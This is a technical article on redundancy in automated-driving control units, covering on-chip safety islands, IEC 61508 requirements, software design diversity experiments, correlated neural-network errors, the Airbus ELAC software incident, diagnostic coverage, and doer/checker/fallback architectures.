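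A safety controller, or safety island, is a small, well-protected processor that monitors a larger one. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, 2023) considers such a controller sufficient for a fail-safe system if it can handle every error of the main processor and bring the system to a safe state in time. If the main processor has to keep working through its errors, a safety controller alone is not enough. Vigli (2024) describes a chip in which a second core monitors a fast, unprotected one, and a hardware queue speeds up the transfer of code and data between them after a failure. A safety controller that could steer the car along a stored stopping path would add a limited form of fail-operation, but it would still stop working if the chip lost power.

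Graphics processors need a different approach because they split each task among many identical compute units. If a program simply runs the same object detection twice, the scheduler may send both copies of a calculation to the same defective unit, which can produce the same error both times. Diverse scheduling assigns the second copy to a different unit and starts it at a different time. Abella and colleagues suggest that a safety island could control this scheduling even on a processor without special hardware. The method takes about twice the computing time, so a designer would probably reserve it for the most important calculations.

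### What IEC 61508 requires

Annex E of IEC 61508-2 sets out conditions for redundant channels on one chip. It grew out of a German proposal with the support of the IFA, an occupational-safety institute. According to IFA's *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012), the main conditions are:

- strict physical separation of the channels into blocks, with a minimum distance between them
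- measures against interference through the power supply, such as a separate supply for each block
- diagnostic coverage of at least 60% in each channel, with a response to any temperature rise that a chip defect causes
- symmetrical routing of the supply lines, and interfaces that don't cross

The designer generally must also analyse common-cause failures beforehand. The annex covers only digital chips. IFA writes that the standards rule out on-chip redundancy where risks are particularly high. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* expresses doubt that a single chip can exceed SIL 3, the second-highest of the four safety levels in IEC 61508.

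The requirement for symmetrical supply lines conflicts slightly with the Vienna finding that asymmetry helps, because a voltage dip on symmetrical lines tends to reach both blocks at the same moment. A designer can keep the supply lines symmetrical and introduce asymmetry by delaying one of the cores.

According to eeNews Europe's *functional safety for integrated circuits*, Annex E also limits the beta factor for failures within the chip to 25%, which is high compared with the 1%, 5% or 10% in the standard's other tables. If each channel fails at 100 FIT and shares a quarter of its failures with its partner, the chip loses both channels at a rate of 25 FIT, two and a half times the ASIL D target. A chip that meets Annex E may therefore be suitable for detecting errors but too unreliable to drive a car alone.

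### Several dies in one package

A chiplet is a small die that shares a package with others. Abella and colleagues want to build their safety island as a chiplet because faults on separate dies are more independent, and the connection between the dies is still fast. The same island could also work with different main processors. However, it could monitor less of what happens inside the main processor and would react more slowly, possibly too slowly to stop an error from spreading.

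Using separate dies removes shared bulk silicon from Kopetz's list, and using different designs also removes shared masks. Two identical chiplets still share masks, so a design error or a badly aligned mask could affect both. Each die can have its own clock and voltage regulator, but both are in the same place under the same cooler and usually depend on the same external supply. Such a package could survive an internal defect that destroys one die, provided the defect doesn't short-circuit the common supply, but it wouldn't survive a cooling failure or water on the board.

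Chiplets therefore improve on a single die, but they protect mainly against defects that start inside one chiplet. There seem to be no published data from cars showing what share of failures these defects cause.

### Which failures one chip can survive

A single SoC can be fail-operational against a flipped bit or a failed core if it has a third core or a second lockstep pair. With delayed comparison, voltage monitoring and an external watchdog, it can also be fail-silent against most brief disturbances that affect all its cores. It can't keep controlling the vehicle after it loses its external supply or its die cracks.

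If a chip fails permanently at Kopetz's rate of 100 FIT, at most one in ten of those failures may disable all its cores if it is to meet the ASIL D target of 10 FIT. That looks achievable. But a chip with no backup elsewhere is a single point of failure, and under the stricter limit of 0.1 FIT, at most one permanent failure in a thousand may disable it completely. The 4% estimated for redundant pairs in nuclear plants is 40 times that share.

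Temporary failures are an even greater obstacle. A voltage dip that resets every core does not damage the chip, but a chip that takes several seconds to restart would be too late in the motorway bend described earlier, where the car would cross the lane marking after about 1.2 seconds. If temporary failures occurred at Kopetz's upper limit of 1,000,000 FIT, at most one in 100,000 could reset the whole chip without exceeding the ASIL D target. Better power supplies might keep resets this rare, but that would be very hard to prove.

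A car without a supervising driver therefore needs at least one more chip that can bring it to a stop, with its own power supply and preferably elsewhere in the car. Redundant cores on each chip are still useful because they handle most flipped bits without a switchover. If they also make each chip reliably stop sending output when it fails, the car needs only two chips, instead of three or four, to keep working after losing one.

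## Using separate and different control units

Mounting a second ECU elsewhere in the car protects against local physical damage, but not against design errors, which are present in every copy of a design. Protecting against those shared errors requires diversity, meaning that the two units use different designs. Two different chips side by side on one board are still exposed to the same local damage.

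Identical copies give some protection against software errors. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely coupled machines and tolerated 82% of software failures. Many of the errors appeared only when the operating system and the programs were in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. Two ECUs that read their sensors at slightly different moments might tolerate a rare timing error in the same way. The second ECU would not help if the program misjudges every overturned lorry, because both ECUs would make the same mistake.

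### What can differ

Each difference between two ECUs removes a particular shared cause and leaves others in place.

| What differs | Shared cause it removes | What can still defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Design errors in the processor | Software that is wrong on any chip |
| Supplier | Errors in one company's tools, libraries or factory | Parts that both suppliers buy from a third company |
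| Compiler | Errors in translating the program into machine code | Errors in the program itself |
| Operating system | Crashes and scheduling errors in one system | Network software that both systems use |
| Algorithm | Situations that one method handles badly | Situations that are hard for every known method |
| Sensors | Conditions that blind one sensor type, such as glare | Objects hidden from every sensor |
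| Training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one data set | Situations too rare for either data set |
| Team | One group's habits and misunderstandings | Errors in the specification that both teams receive |

Some differences between control units do much more to prevent shared faults than others. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, compared nine experiments in which separate teams wrote the same program, and found that the choice of programming language had little to do with how many faults the versions shared. If a carmaker's braking rule is faulty, writing it in two languages is expensive and leaves the same fault in both versions.

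Cost is the usual objection to separately written software. Littlewood and colleagues note that each version must be coded separately, but the teams can share the requirements and test their versions against each other. Coding is now much cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started using language models to write many programs from one specification. But if the same model writes the software for both ECUs, an assessor should probably count the two versions as the work of one team.

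A carmaker might still pay for different software because testing alone may not make complex driving software safe enough. In a TTTech Auto patent, *Fault-tolerant method and device for controlling an autonomous technical system*, Poledna, Niedrist and colleagues (2019) argue that thorough testing can bring such software to ASIL B, which they equate with fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, but not to the ASIL D rate of 10⁻⁸. They therefore propose running at least two processing paths on separate fault-containment units, with different algorithms, different input data or both, and letting a simple program choose between the results.

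If each path fails 10⁻⁶ times per hour, the pair reaches 10⁻⁸ failures per hour only if at most one failure in a hundred affects both paths. The paths therefore have to be fairly close to fully independent.

### An experiment with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. The test examined N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the results. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

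The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same one million random cases and compared them with a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

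Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, about 127 such cases would have been expected.

The average hides large differences between pairs. In the table, the first program in each pair comes from Virginia and the second from Irvine.

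| Programs | Failures of the first | Failures of the second | Both failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 12 | 2,297 | 427 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 | 9,656 | 15 | 11 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 | 427 | 71 | 0.03 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 | 936 | 323 | 0.3 |

Programs 3 and 12 failed together exactly as often as expected by chance. Program 8 never failed without program 20 failing too, so program 20 was useless as a backup for it. All the students followed the same rules, so nobody could have distinguished these pairs by looking at how the students worked.

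The average Virginia program failed in 433 of the million cases and the average Irvine program in 837. Across the 162 possible pairs of one Virginia and one Irvine program, both programs failed in about 11 cases on average, compared with 0.4 if their failures were independent. A second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 40 or more, provided that something could always tell which program was right. That benefit is large, but 30 times smaller than it would be with independent failures. Between 1.3% and 2.5% of a program's failures were shared, so a typical pair would narrowly exceed the 1% limit for reaching ASIL D from two ASIL B paths.

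Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the comparison had limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle can be zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. The student with the most experience in real-time programming made several of the same mistakes as others.

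Critics objected that the programmers were students. The programs were also short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. Bishop adds that the task may have been close to a worst case because its specification contains many "or" conditions. An error in one condition has no effect when another condition is true, so errors in different programs show up in the same few cases, when all the other conditions are false.

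Later experiments had mixed results. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs for inertial guidance, voting among three programs reduced failures only fourfold on average compared with a single program. In a flight-control experiment with Rockwell, the reduction was about 13-fold. Bishop attributes the larger reduction mainly to better programs, which had fewer faults in common. Knight and Leveson advised against relying on multiple versions in life-critical systems until there was more evidence, but they didn't reject the approach.

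### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already published an explanation. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, both programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, the probability that both fail is

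$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates, which would be the probability of both programs failing together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Because some inputs are harder than others, the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never copy from each other or use the same textbook. In driving, for example, roadworks in heavy rain are harder than an empty motorway in dry weather.

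As with processors left too long without repair, a vote does more harm than good on inputs that most programmers get wrong.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own hard inputs, described by θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

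Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B. Separate teams are therefore not enough, and the project has to require them to use different methods, for example by giving one team cameras and the other radar.

Bishop reports a study of programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often pairs of them caused failures together. Some pairs did so much less often than chance would predict. In one such pair, the faulty function in one program always produced a 1 when it failed, and the one in the other program always produced a 0. Since the correct answer was always 0 or 1, the two could never be wrong at the same time.

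Different faults can also cause failures at the same time more often than expected. In the NASA experiment, two programs had unrelated faults in the code that identifies broken sensors. Both tended to fail when a sensor changed from working to broken, because the code had to detect that change. Two different ECUs could also fail together when a radar drops out, since each then switches to software that it rarely uses.

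### Two neural networks

Engineers can't correct every error of an object-recognition neural network the way they can correct a faulty line of code once they have found it. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres with a distance error of at most one metre. No current perception system achieves this with certainty, and enough testing will always turn up exceptions. Some errors will therefore remain in both networks, and the benefit of using two depends on how often both miss the same pedestrian.

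In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2022) found that networks with the same image-recognition task made correlated errors, even when the networks had separate training data, designs and training. Giving the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation more, but not enough to treat the errors as independent. The experiments used simple images, and there seem to be no public measurements of how often the networks in today's cars miss the same pedestrian.

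In a hypothetical example, two camera networks each miss 1% of pedestrians, or 1,000 in 100,000 encounters. If their errors were independent, both would miss the pedestrian in 0.01% of encounters, or 10 in 100,000.

Suppose that a tenth of the encounters happen in the dark, where each network misses 9.1% of pedestrians. Each misses only 0.1% in daylight, so the average is still 1%. In the dark, both networks miss the same pedestrian in 0.83% of encounters, or 83 out of 10,000, and daylight adds almost none. Across all encounters, the joint error rate is about eight times the product of the networks' average error rates, even though neither network influences the other.

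Replacing one camera network with a radar network changes the result, even if the radar network also misses 1% overall. Suppose a tenth of encounters are hard for the radar network, such as those with pedestrians next to metal crash barriers, and its miss rates in hard and other encounters are the same as before.

| Second network | Pedestrians missed by both, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Camera, also weak in the dark | 83 |
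| Radar, weak near barriers, which are equally common by day and night | 10 |
| Radar, weak near barriers, which never occur in the dark | 2 |

In the last row, Littlewood and Miller's covariance is negative. Real sensors are unlikely to complement each other this well. If one pedestrian in a thousand steps out from behind a parked van too late for any sensor, every row gains about 100 joint misses. Driving more slowly helps with these misses, but adding a second ECU does not.

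A manufacturer that wants to claim a safety benefit from using two networks should run both on the same recorded encounters and count those that both miss, with separate counts for darkness, rain and other hard conditions. You can't distinguish the first row from the last using only each network's own error rate.

### Aircraft flight computers

Airliners have relied on different types of computer for decades. Slides from Airbus (2004) describe separate protections against physical faults and design errors. To handle physical faults, each flight computer has one half that commands and another that monitors, and further computers are on standby. Airbus also uses two different types of computer to guard against design errors.

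On the A320, these types are the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) and the spoiler and elevator computer (SEC). Thomson-CSF originally built the two ELACs around Motorola processors, and Sfena built the three SECs around Intel processors. A teaching note, *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*, adds that the programming languages and teams also differ, and that the secondary computers have simpler software with only the critical functions. A car's backup could likewise be limited to stopping the car safely, since a simpler program has fewer places for errors.

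The makers of the ELAC and SEC have since become part of the same company, Thales, which now lists both computers among its products. The designs remain different, but an assessor who gave credit for having two suppliers would have to check what the two product lines now share.

For the 777, Boeing used different processors but decided against separately written software, according to Littlewood and colleagues. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing valued as a defence against errors in the requirements. Bishop's figures give this argument some support. In one experiment with reactor software, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Communication between engineers might remove such faults, which having separate teams write the software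 does not.

Using different programs is easier if the system they control can safely switch off. As Knight and Leveson describe, two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. That was enough because the crew could continue and land without the system. A car on a motorway can't disconnect its steering, so it also needs a way to decide which program to follow.

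### The A320 software withdrawal

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes US accident investigators' records. The French investigation authority BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the event lasted four to five seconds and "likely" occurred during a switchover between elevator aileron computers (ELACs). AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that the airline identified ELAC 2 as faulty.

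Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that the ELAC B hardware was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran L104 software. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to install an earlier software version on both ELACs before the next flight. About 6,000 jets were potentially affected, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). The work took about three hours per aircraft, and fewer than 100 aircraft still needed it when FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* appeared.

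Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that software partly determines whether a bit flipped by radiation matters. Error-correcting memory doesn't protect the registers inside the processor. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues therefore stored every critical value three times, so that the software could detect and repair a corrupted copy. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that lacked such protection and that no other channel checked, but he calls this a guess.

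The investigators haven't confirmed a cause, and the link to solar radiation is Airbus's explanation. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still described a malfunction of the ELAC only as a "possible contributing factor". The US investigators use the same phrase for a concern with the ELAC's software design and describe the investigation as ongoing.

If Airbus is right, the case combines a random fault with a shared one. A particle would normally disturb only one computer at a time, but the weakness that made it dangerous was in both ELACs of thousands of aircraft, so a second identical ELAC couldn't remove it. Diversity limited which computers had the weakness, since the alert treated every ELAC with the newer hardware version, ELAC E, as unaffected and required no changes to the SECs. But a different backup computer helps only if the system stops the wrong command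 quickly enough. Here, the aircraft pitched down before the autopilot corrected it, and people were injured.

### What different ECUs still share

Two ECUs can differ in every row of the earlier table and still fail together, most likely because of errors in their shared specification. In the reactor project that Bishop describes, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote three programs, and every fault the researchers found by comparing them came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. If a carmaker's specification omits the rule that trams have priority at certain junctions, even two excellent teams will write software that pulls out in front of a tram. Corrections to the specification can also spread errors, since they go to every team.

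Maps can also cause both ECUs to make the same mistake. If both use a map that shows three lanes where roadworks have left two, both may plan to drive in the missing lane. A backup that relies only on its sensors would avoid this, though it might have to drive more slowly.

Updates can undo diversity after the car has been sold. Two different ECUs need different update files, but both usually come from one server and follow one release schedule. A new version of the map or the message format between the ECUs may have to go to both on the same day.

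The ECUs also need synchronized clocks. Poledna and colleagues give all computers and sensors a shared, fault-tolerant clock, so that all paths capture the road at the same moment and their results are comparable. If that clock jumps by 100 milliseconds, a car at 130 km/h may misplace stationary objects by 3.6 metres, and both ECUs will make this error in the same direction. The vehicle's power supply also remains a shared cause of failure, even when the chips are different.

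Unlike the other causes, attackers look for whatever the ECUs have in common. If the ECUs run different operating systems, an attacker may have to find two security holes instead of one. But an attacker who has found both can exploit them at the same time, and a stolen key for signing updates could compromise both ECUs at once. Failure rates measured in ordinary driving don't predict how often such attacks will happen.

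## Detecting faults and deciding which channel drives

Separation and diversity make two ECUs less likely to be wrong at once, but they don't determine which ECU to follow when the outputs differ. So the car also needs a way to detect faults and a rule for choosing between channels.

### Reliability and self-diagnosis

In theory, a 1oo2 pair has the lowest failure probability of the three arrangements in the table, where each processor is assumed to fail with probability 0.001 during a drive.

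| Arrangement | Calculated probability of losing the function | If one processor sends a wrong steering angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 10⁻⁶ | The outputs differ, and nothing shows which is right |
| 2oo2 | 2 × 10⁻³ | The outputs differ, and the pair stops |
| 2oo3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | The other two processors outvote it |

The 1oo2 figure is correct only if every failed processor stops sending output. Suppose 30% of failed processors send wrong output instead, and the car, unable to tell which processor is correct, follows one of the two at random. It then follows a wrong command with probability 3 × 10⁻⁴, 300 times the figure in the table. A 2oo2 pair passes on a wrong command only if both processors make the same error, but it stops about twice as often as a single processor. A 2oo3 vote avoids both problems but needs a third processor and a voter.

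Julitz and colleagues rejected 1ooN arrangements for this reason, but they also write that better monitoring for such systems would reduce complexity and increase reliability. Carmakers seem to have taken this approach. According to Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road*, Level 3 systems are generally 1oo2D (one-out-of-two with diagnostics). The dual fail-safe design is of the same type, since either ECU can drive and the comparison inside each one provides the diagnostics.

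A processor can also find faults without comparing itself with a second processor. Elektrobit's *The safe state* lists checksums, plausibility tests, threshold checks and self-tests that run while the system operates.

| Method | Example of a fault it detects | Example of a fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | A processor that hangs | A processor that sends wrong results on time |
| Checksum | A message that changes on its way | A value that was already wrong before sending |
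| Self-test | A memory bit stuck at zero | A bit that flips between two tests |
| Plausibility or threshold check | A speed that jumps by 40 km/h in a hundredth of a second | A speed that is 5% too high |
| Comparison with another channel | A steering angle that only one channel computes | An error that both channels share |

Elektrobit points out that errors become more critical towards the end of the processing chain, because less redundant data remains to check them against. If a camera misses a lorry, the radar may still detect it. Once the software has merged the sensor data and planned a path, there may be only one steering angle and nothing to compare it with. Elektrobit adds that longer operating times make run-time tests necessary. A self-test at start-up may be enough for a commuter's car, but a robotaxi might run all day without restarting.

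### The cost of missing a fault

Take an active ECU and a standby ECU, each of which fails during a drive with probability q. The diagnostic coverage c is the fraction of faults that the car detects in time to switch over. The system can fail in two ways. Either the active ECU fails and nothing detects it, with probability (1 − c)q, or the car detects the failure but the standby has failed too, with probability cq². Together this gives

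$$P \approx (1-c)\,q + c\,q^2$$

At q = 0.001 and c = 99%, undetected faults contribute 10⁻⁵ and double failures only about 10⁻⁶.

| Coverage | Undetected faults | Double failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 99% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99.9% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 99.99% | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The pair needs about 99.8% coverage to match a 2oo3 vote with a perfect voter. Coverage matters more when the ECUs are more reliable. At q = 10⁻⁵ and 99% coverage, undetected faults cause a thousand times as many system failures as double failures do.

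The term 1 − c plays the same role as β in the common-cause formula. Both are fractions of single failures that the backup can't compensate for, and adding a second standby ECU would reduce neither. The two fractions add up. If β is 1%, raising coverage from 99% to 99.99% only halves the failure probability, because the common causes remain.

Like the earlier formulas, this one applies only if everything worked when the drive began. If the standby has gone untested for 400 hours of driving, at 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, the chance that it has already failed is about 4%, and the double-failure term grows from 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. That is four times the contribution of undetected faults at 99% coverage, so a car has to test its standby as carefully as the ECU that is driving.

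High coverage is as hard to demonstrate as a low beta factor. To show 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence, engineers would have to inject about 3,000 faults, and the system would have to detect every one. The injected faults would also have to resemble those that occur on the road. Bit flips are easy to inject, but it's much less clear what a representative sample of software errors would look like.

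### When healthy channels disagree

Lockstep cores should produce bit-identical outputs, but diverse channels can produce different outputs without a fault. Poledna and colleagues give the example of a boulder in the road. One program may steer around it to the left and another to the right, and both are correct. A voter that averaged the two outputs would steer the car towards the boulder, and a strict comparator would report a fault.

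If outputs differ only slightly, checking that they are similar is enough, which engineers call inexact voting. The tolerance must be wide enough that harmless differences don't stop the car, but narrow enough to catch real errors. At 130 km/h, a one-degree error in heading moves the car sideways by about 60 centimetres per second, so a car 90 centimetres from the lane marking crosses it in about 1.4 seconds.

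Inexact agreement can also be ambiguous. With a tolerance of half a degree, a steering angle of 0.4 degrees agrees with both 0 and 0.8 degrees, but 0 and 0.8 degrees differ by more than the tolerance. The designer has to specify what the voter does in such cases.

If one processing path steers left round a boulder and another steers right, no sensible tolerance can treat their outputs as equal. Poledna and colleagues therefore leave the choice to a simple program, the decider, rather than to the complex programs. Each path proposes several trajectories and rates them for safety and effectiveness. The decider picks one that at least two of the three paths have proposed and rated well. If all three paths offer both ways round the boulder, the decider can choose the left.

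The decider can run as three identical copies. Because the copies are deterministic and receive the same proposals, their outputs should match exactly, and the actuator control can compare them bit by bit. In another version, two paths plan the route to the destination and a third plans only a safe stop. The decider uses the safe stop if it finds no match between the first two paths' plans.

### Doer, checker and fallback

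A speaker in TTTech Auto's *We need to have redundancy*, an account of an expert discussion, objects that comparison fails for many functions because "there isn't a single right answer". In the doer/checker pattern, one unit, the doer, plans the drive, and another, the checker, tests the plan against acceptance criteria, so the two don't have to agree on a single plan. At the boulder, the checker only has to test whether the planned path is clear and stays on the road, so it can accept a path around either side.

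A doer and a checker alone can only stop the car's output when the plan is bad. Adding a fallback unit that plans a minimal risk manoeuvre makes the arrangement fail-operational.

The working group cited earlier on independence compared this pattern with others in a 2023 report. The group is part of The Autonomous, a network of companies and researchers that TTTech Auto started in 2019. According to Fraunhofer, it sorted published designs into three families: monolithic, with one channel; symmetric, with equal channels; and asymmetric, with channels that have different jobs. It rated them for availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise without a fault, such as those caused by a camera's poor night vision.

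The designs it found most suitable all combined a doer, a checker and a fallback. They rated well partly because this pattern makes it easier to divide an ASIL D requirement between independent parts, each of which then has to meet a lower level. The ratings were qualitative, so they don't show how much safer these designs are.

The doer/checker pattern depends heavily on the checker. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) criticises an earlier doer/checker design for relying on an ideal monitor. It proposes layers with different monitoring techniques, so that the car stays fail-operational even if a monitor is faulty.

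A checker that raises false alarms can make a car less safe than having no checker at all. *The Safety Shell* (2023) gives the example of a checker that detects a ghost object and triggers a harsh fallback manoeuvre. Suppose a checker raises one false alarm every 10,000 hours. A fleet of one million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would then make 40,000 unnecessary emergency manoeuvres a year. If one in a thousand caused a crash, that would be 40 crashes a year, ten times the number of failures that the ASIL D target allows in the same fleet. *The Safety Shell* also warns that the fallback must be acceptable everywhere the car may drive. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway, for example, is not acceptable.

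A checker can also miss the same things as the doer. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes two monitors for perception. One compares the outputs of several AI models and excludes inconsistent models from the vote. The other switches to a fallback that uses no AI when it detects an object outside the training data. The second monitor could help if every model misreads an overturned lorry in the same way, because their outputs would agree and the first monitor would not detect the error.

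### Kopetz's driving architecture

Kopetz, who argued that a chip is a single fault-containment unit, has also proposed an architecture for automated driving. TrustMotion describes its four subsystems:

- The primary system plans the normal drive.
- The fallback system continuously plans a safe stop.
- The monitoring system checks both plans.
- The decision system forwards an approved plan to the actuators and prefers the primary's.

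The first three systems are complex, and each forms one fault-containment unit that may fail in any way. The decision system consists of two simple units. Measures such as lockstep restrict how these can fail, and the actuators select one output in each cycle.

Drago and colleagues describe how the architecture reacts to failures. The monitor has its own model of the surroundings and checks that the decision units received the same data that the primary and fallback sent.

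| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The primary is silent, or the monitor rejects its plan | The fallback brings the car to a controlled stop |
| The fallback is silent, or the monitor rejects its plan | The primary brings the car to a controlled stop |
| The monitor is silent | The car carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre |
| One decision unit is silent | The other one continues |
| Both decision units are silent | The car carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre |
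| The monitor approves a dangerous plan | The car follows it |

The car follows a dangerous plan only if two complex units fail, the one that makes the plan and the one that approves it. The architecture therefore needs at least three separate units for its complex parts. If the primary and the monitor shared an ECU, one fault could both produce a dangerous plan and cause it to be approved. If the monitor and the fallback shared one, a fault could make the monitor reject a good plan from the primary and approve a bad one from the fallback. If the primary and the fallback shared one, a power failure would disable both and leave only the stored manoeuvre, which runs without sensing the road.

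Even this small design has 3³ × 2² = 108 possible combinations of unit states at any one moment, if each of the three complex units can be working, silent or wrong and each of the two decision units can be working or silent. Failures can also occur in different orders, which multiplies the cases. Wilfried Steiner writes on the TrustMotion page that people checking them by hand can easily overlook some. His team therefore used model checking, in which a program checks every sequence of states that a model allows. Steiner calls this exhaustive fault simulation and reports that it showed the architecture to be safe.

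The result covers the decision logic under the model's assumptions. If an outdated map misleads both the primary and the monitor, two units have failed together, and the car no longer has the separate fault-containment units that the model assumes. The check also doesn't provide a failure rate.

Other engineers have checked the switching logic of two-channel systems in the same way. In the BMW system that Schmid and colleagues verified, activating automated driving makes the nominal channel active and leaves the fallback channel ready. The proof assumes that the fallback behaves the same way whichever failure triggered it. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) covers a dual fail-safe vehicle control system with a normal mode and three fallback channels. Which fallback takes over depends on which ECU or subsystem has failed. The designers saved parts by not duplicating everything,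 but this made the switching logic more complicated.

### A supervisor that can always take over

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) divides the work between a nominal channel that drives and a supervisor channel that monitors it. The supervisor has its own highly reliable sensors and a simpler planner that can bring the car to a safe stop. This planner runs all the time, so it is ready when the supervisor switches the nominal channel off.

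The supervisor applies two kinds of test. Internal tests look for signs of a fault inside the nominal channel, such as an error report or a difference between the path it planned and the path the car is taking. External tests look at the traffic. The driving situation m is acceptable if the estimated risk over the next Δt seconds stays below a limit:

$$\hat{R}(m, \Delta t) < R_{\max}$$

Exceeding the limit doesn't prove that the nominal channel is faulty, because another driver may have cut in. In that case, the nominal channel should brake or swerve. The supervisor takes over only if the nominal channel doesn't start such a manoeuvre, or if an internal test fails during it. Letting the nominal channel respond first reduces unnecessary takeovers, but delays the takeover when that channel is faulty.

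The nominal channel can also monitor the supervisor. In one version, the supervisor sends a regular signal to show that it is running, and if the signal stops, the nominal channel detects that the car has lost its backup. This is a simple way to find the hidden standby failures that made the double-failure term so large, but it misses a broken planner if the supervisor keeps sending the signal.

Törngren and colleagues also list what should detect each type of fault. Both channels should detect hardware and software faults in either one. For common-cause faults, they list no detector, only careful design to guard against them. Whether the supervisor can compensate for the nominal channel's weak perception remains an open question, because simpler and more cautious perception may add false alarms. Törngren and colleagues also consider it difficult to write constraints that cover every relevant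 hazard.

*AD-EYE* (Mohan and Törngren, 2019) tested the design in a simulator. The nominal channel ran Autoware, an open-source driving program, on simulated sensor data that included occlusions and bad weather. The supervisor received the true position of everything in the simulated world. It could always override the nominal channel and could trigger a safe stop when it found unsafe behaviour.

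Because the supervisor had perfect data, it was a useful reference for testing the nominal channel. But the simulation can't show how often a supervisor with real sensors would miss a danger or brake for an obstacle that isn't there. This gap is important because the supervisor can always override the nominal channel, even when the supervisor is wrong.

### Four architectures in one model

Drago and colleagues compared four designs from the working group's reference set for a Level 4 motorway system. Two of the five researchers work at TTTech Auto.

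| Design | Complex units | After the first failure of a complex unit |
|---|---|---|
| Three-channel vote | Three equal channels | Usually drives on with two |
| Kopetz's architecture | Primary, monitor, fallback | Stops |
| Layered doer/checker | Primary and its checker, backup and its checker | Drives on if only the backup layer has failed |
| AD-EYE | Nominal channel, supervisor, fallback | Usually stops |

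Each design also has two simple units that vote or select. In AD-EYE, the supervisor sets limits within which the nominal channel may drive, and nothing checks the fallback's plan.

Drago and colleagues assume that every complex unit fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and every simple unit at 10⁻⁶. Some complex-unit failures have a common cause that disables two or more of these units at once. They varied the share of such failures from 5% to 20%, with 12.5% as the middle value, though their discussion of the results gives the upper end as 15%. In the middle case, 30% of failed complex units send wrong output and the stored stopping manoeuvre succeeds 85% of the time. Healthy channels in the three-channel vote disagree 10⁻⁴ (high), 10⁻⁵ (medium) or 10⁻⁶ (low) times per hour.

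The model does not include repair, and every car eventually ends in a safe stop or in an unsafe state. Safety is the probability that the car has not reached the unsafe state, so a car that has stopped safely counts as a success. Reliability is the probability that the car is still driving.

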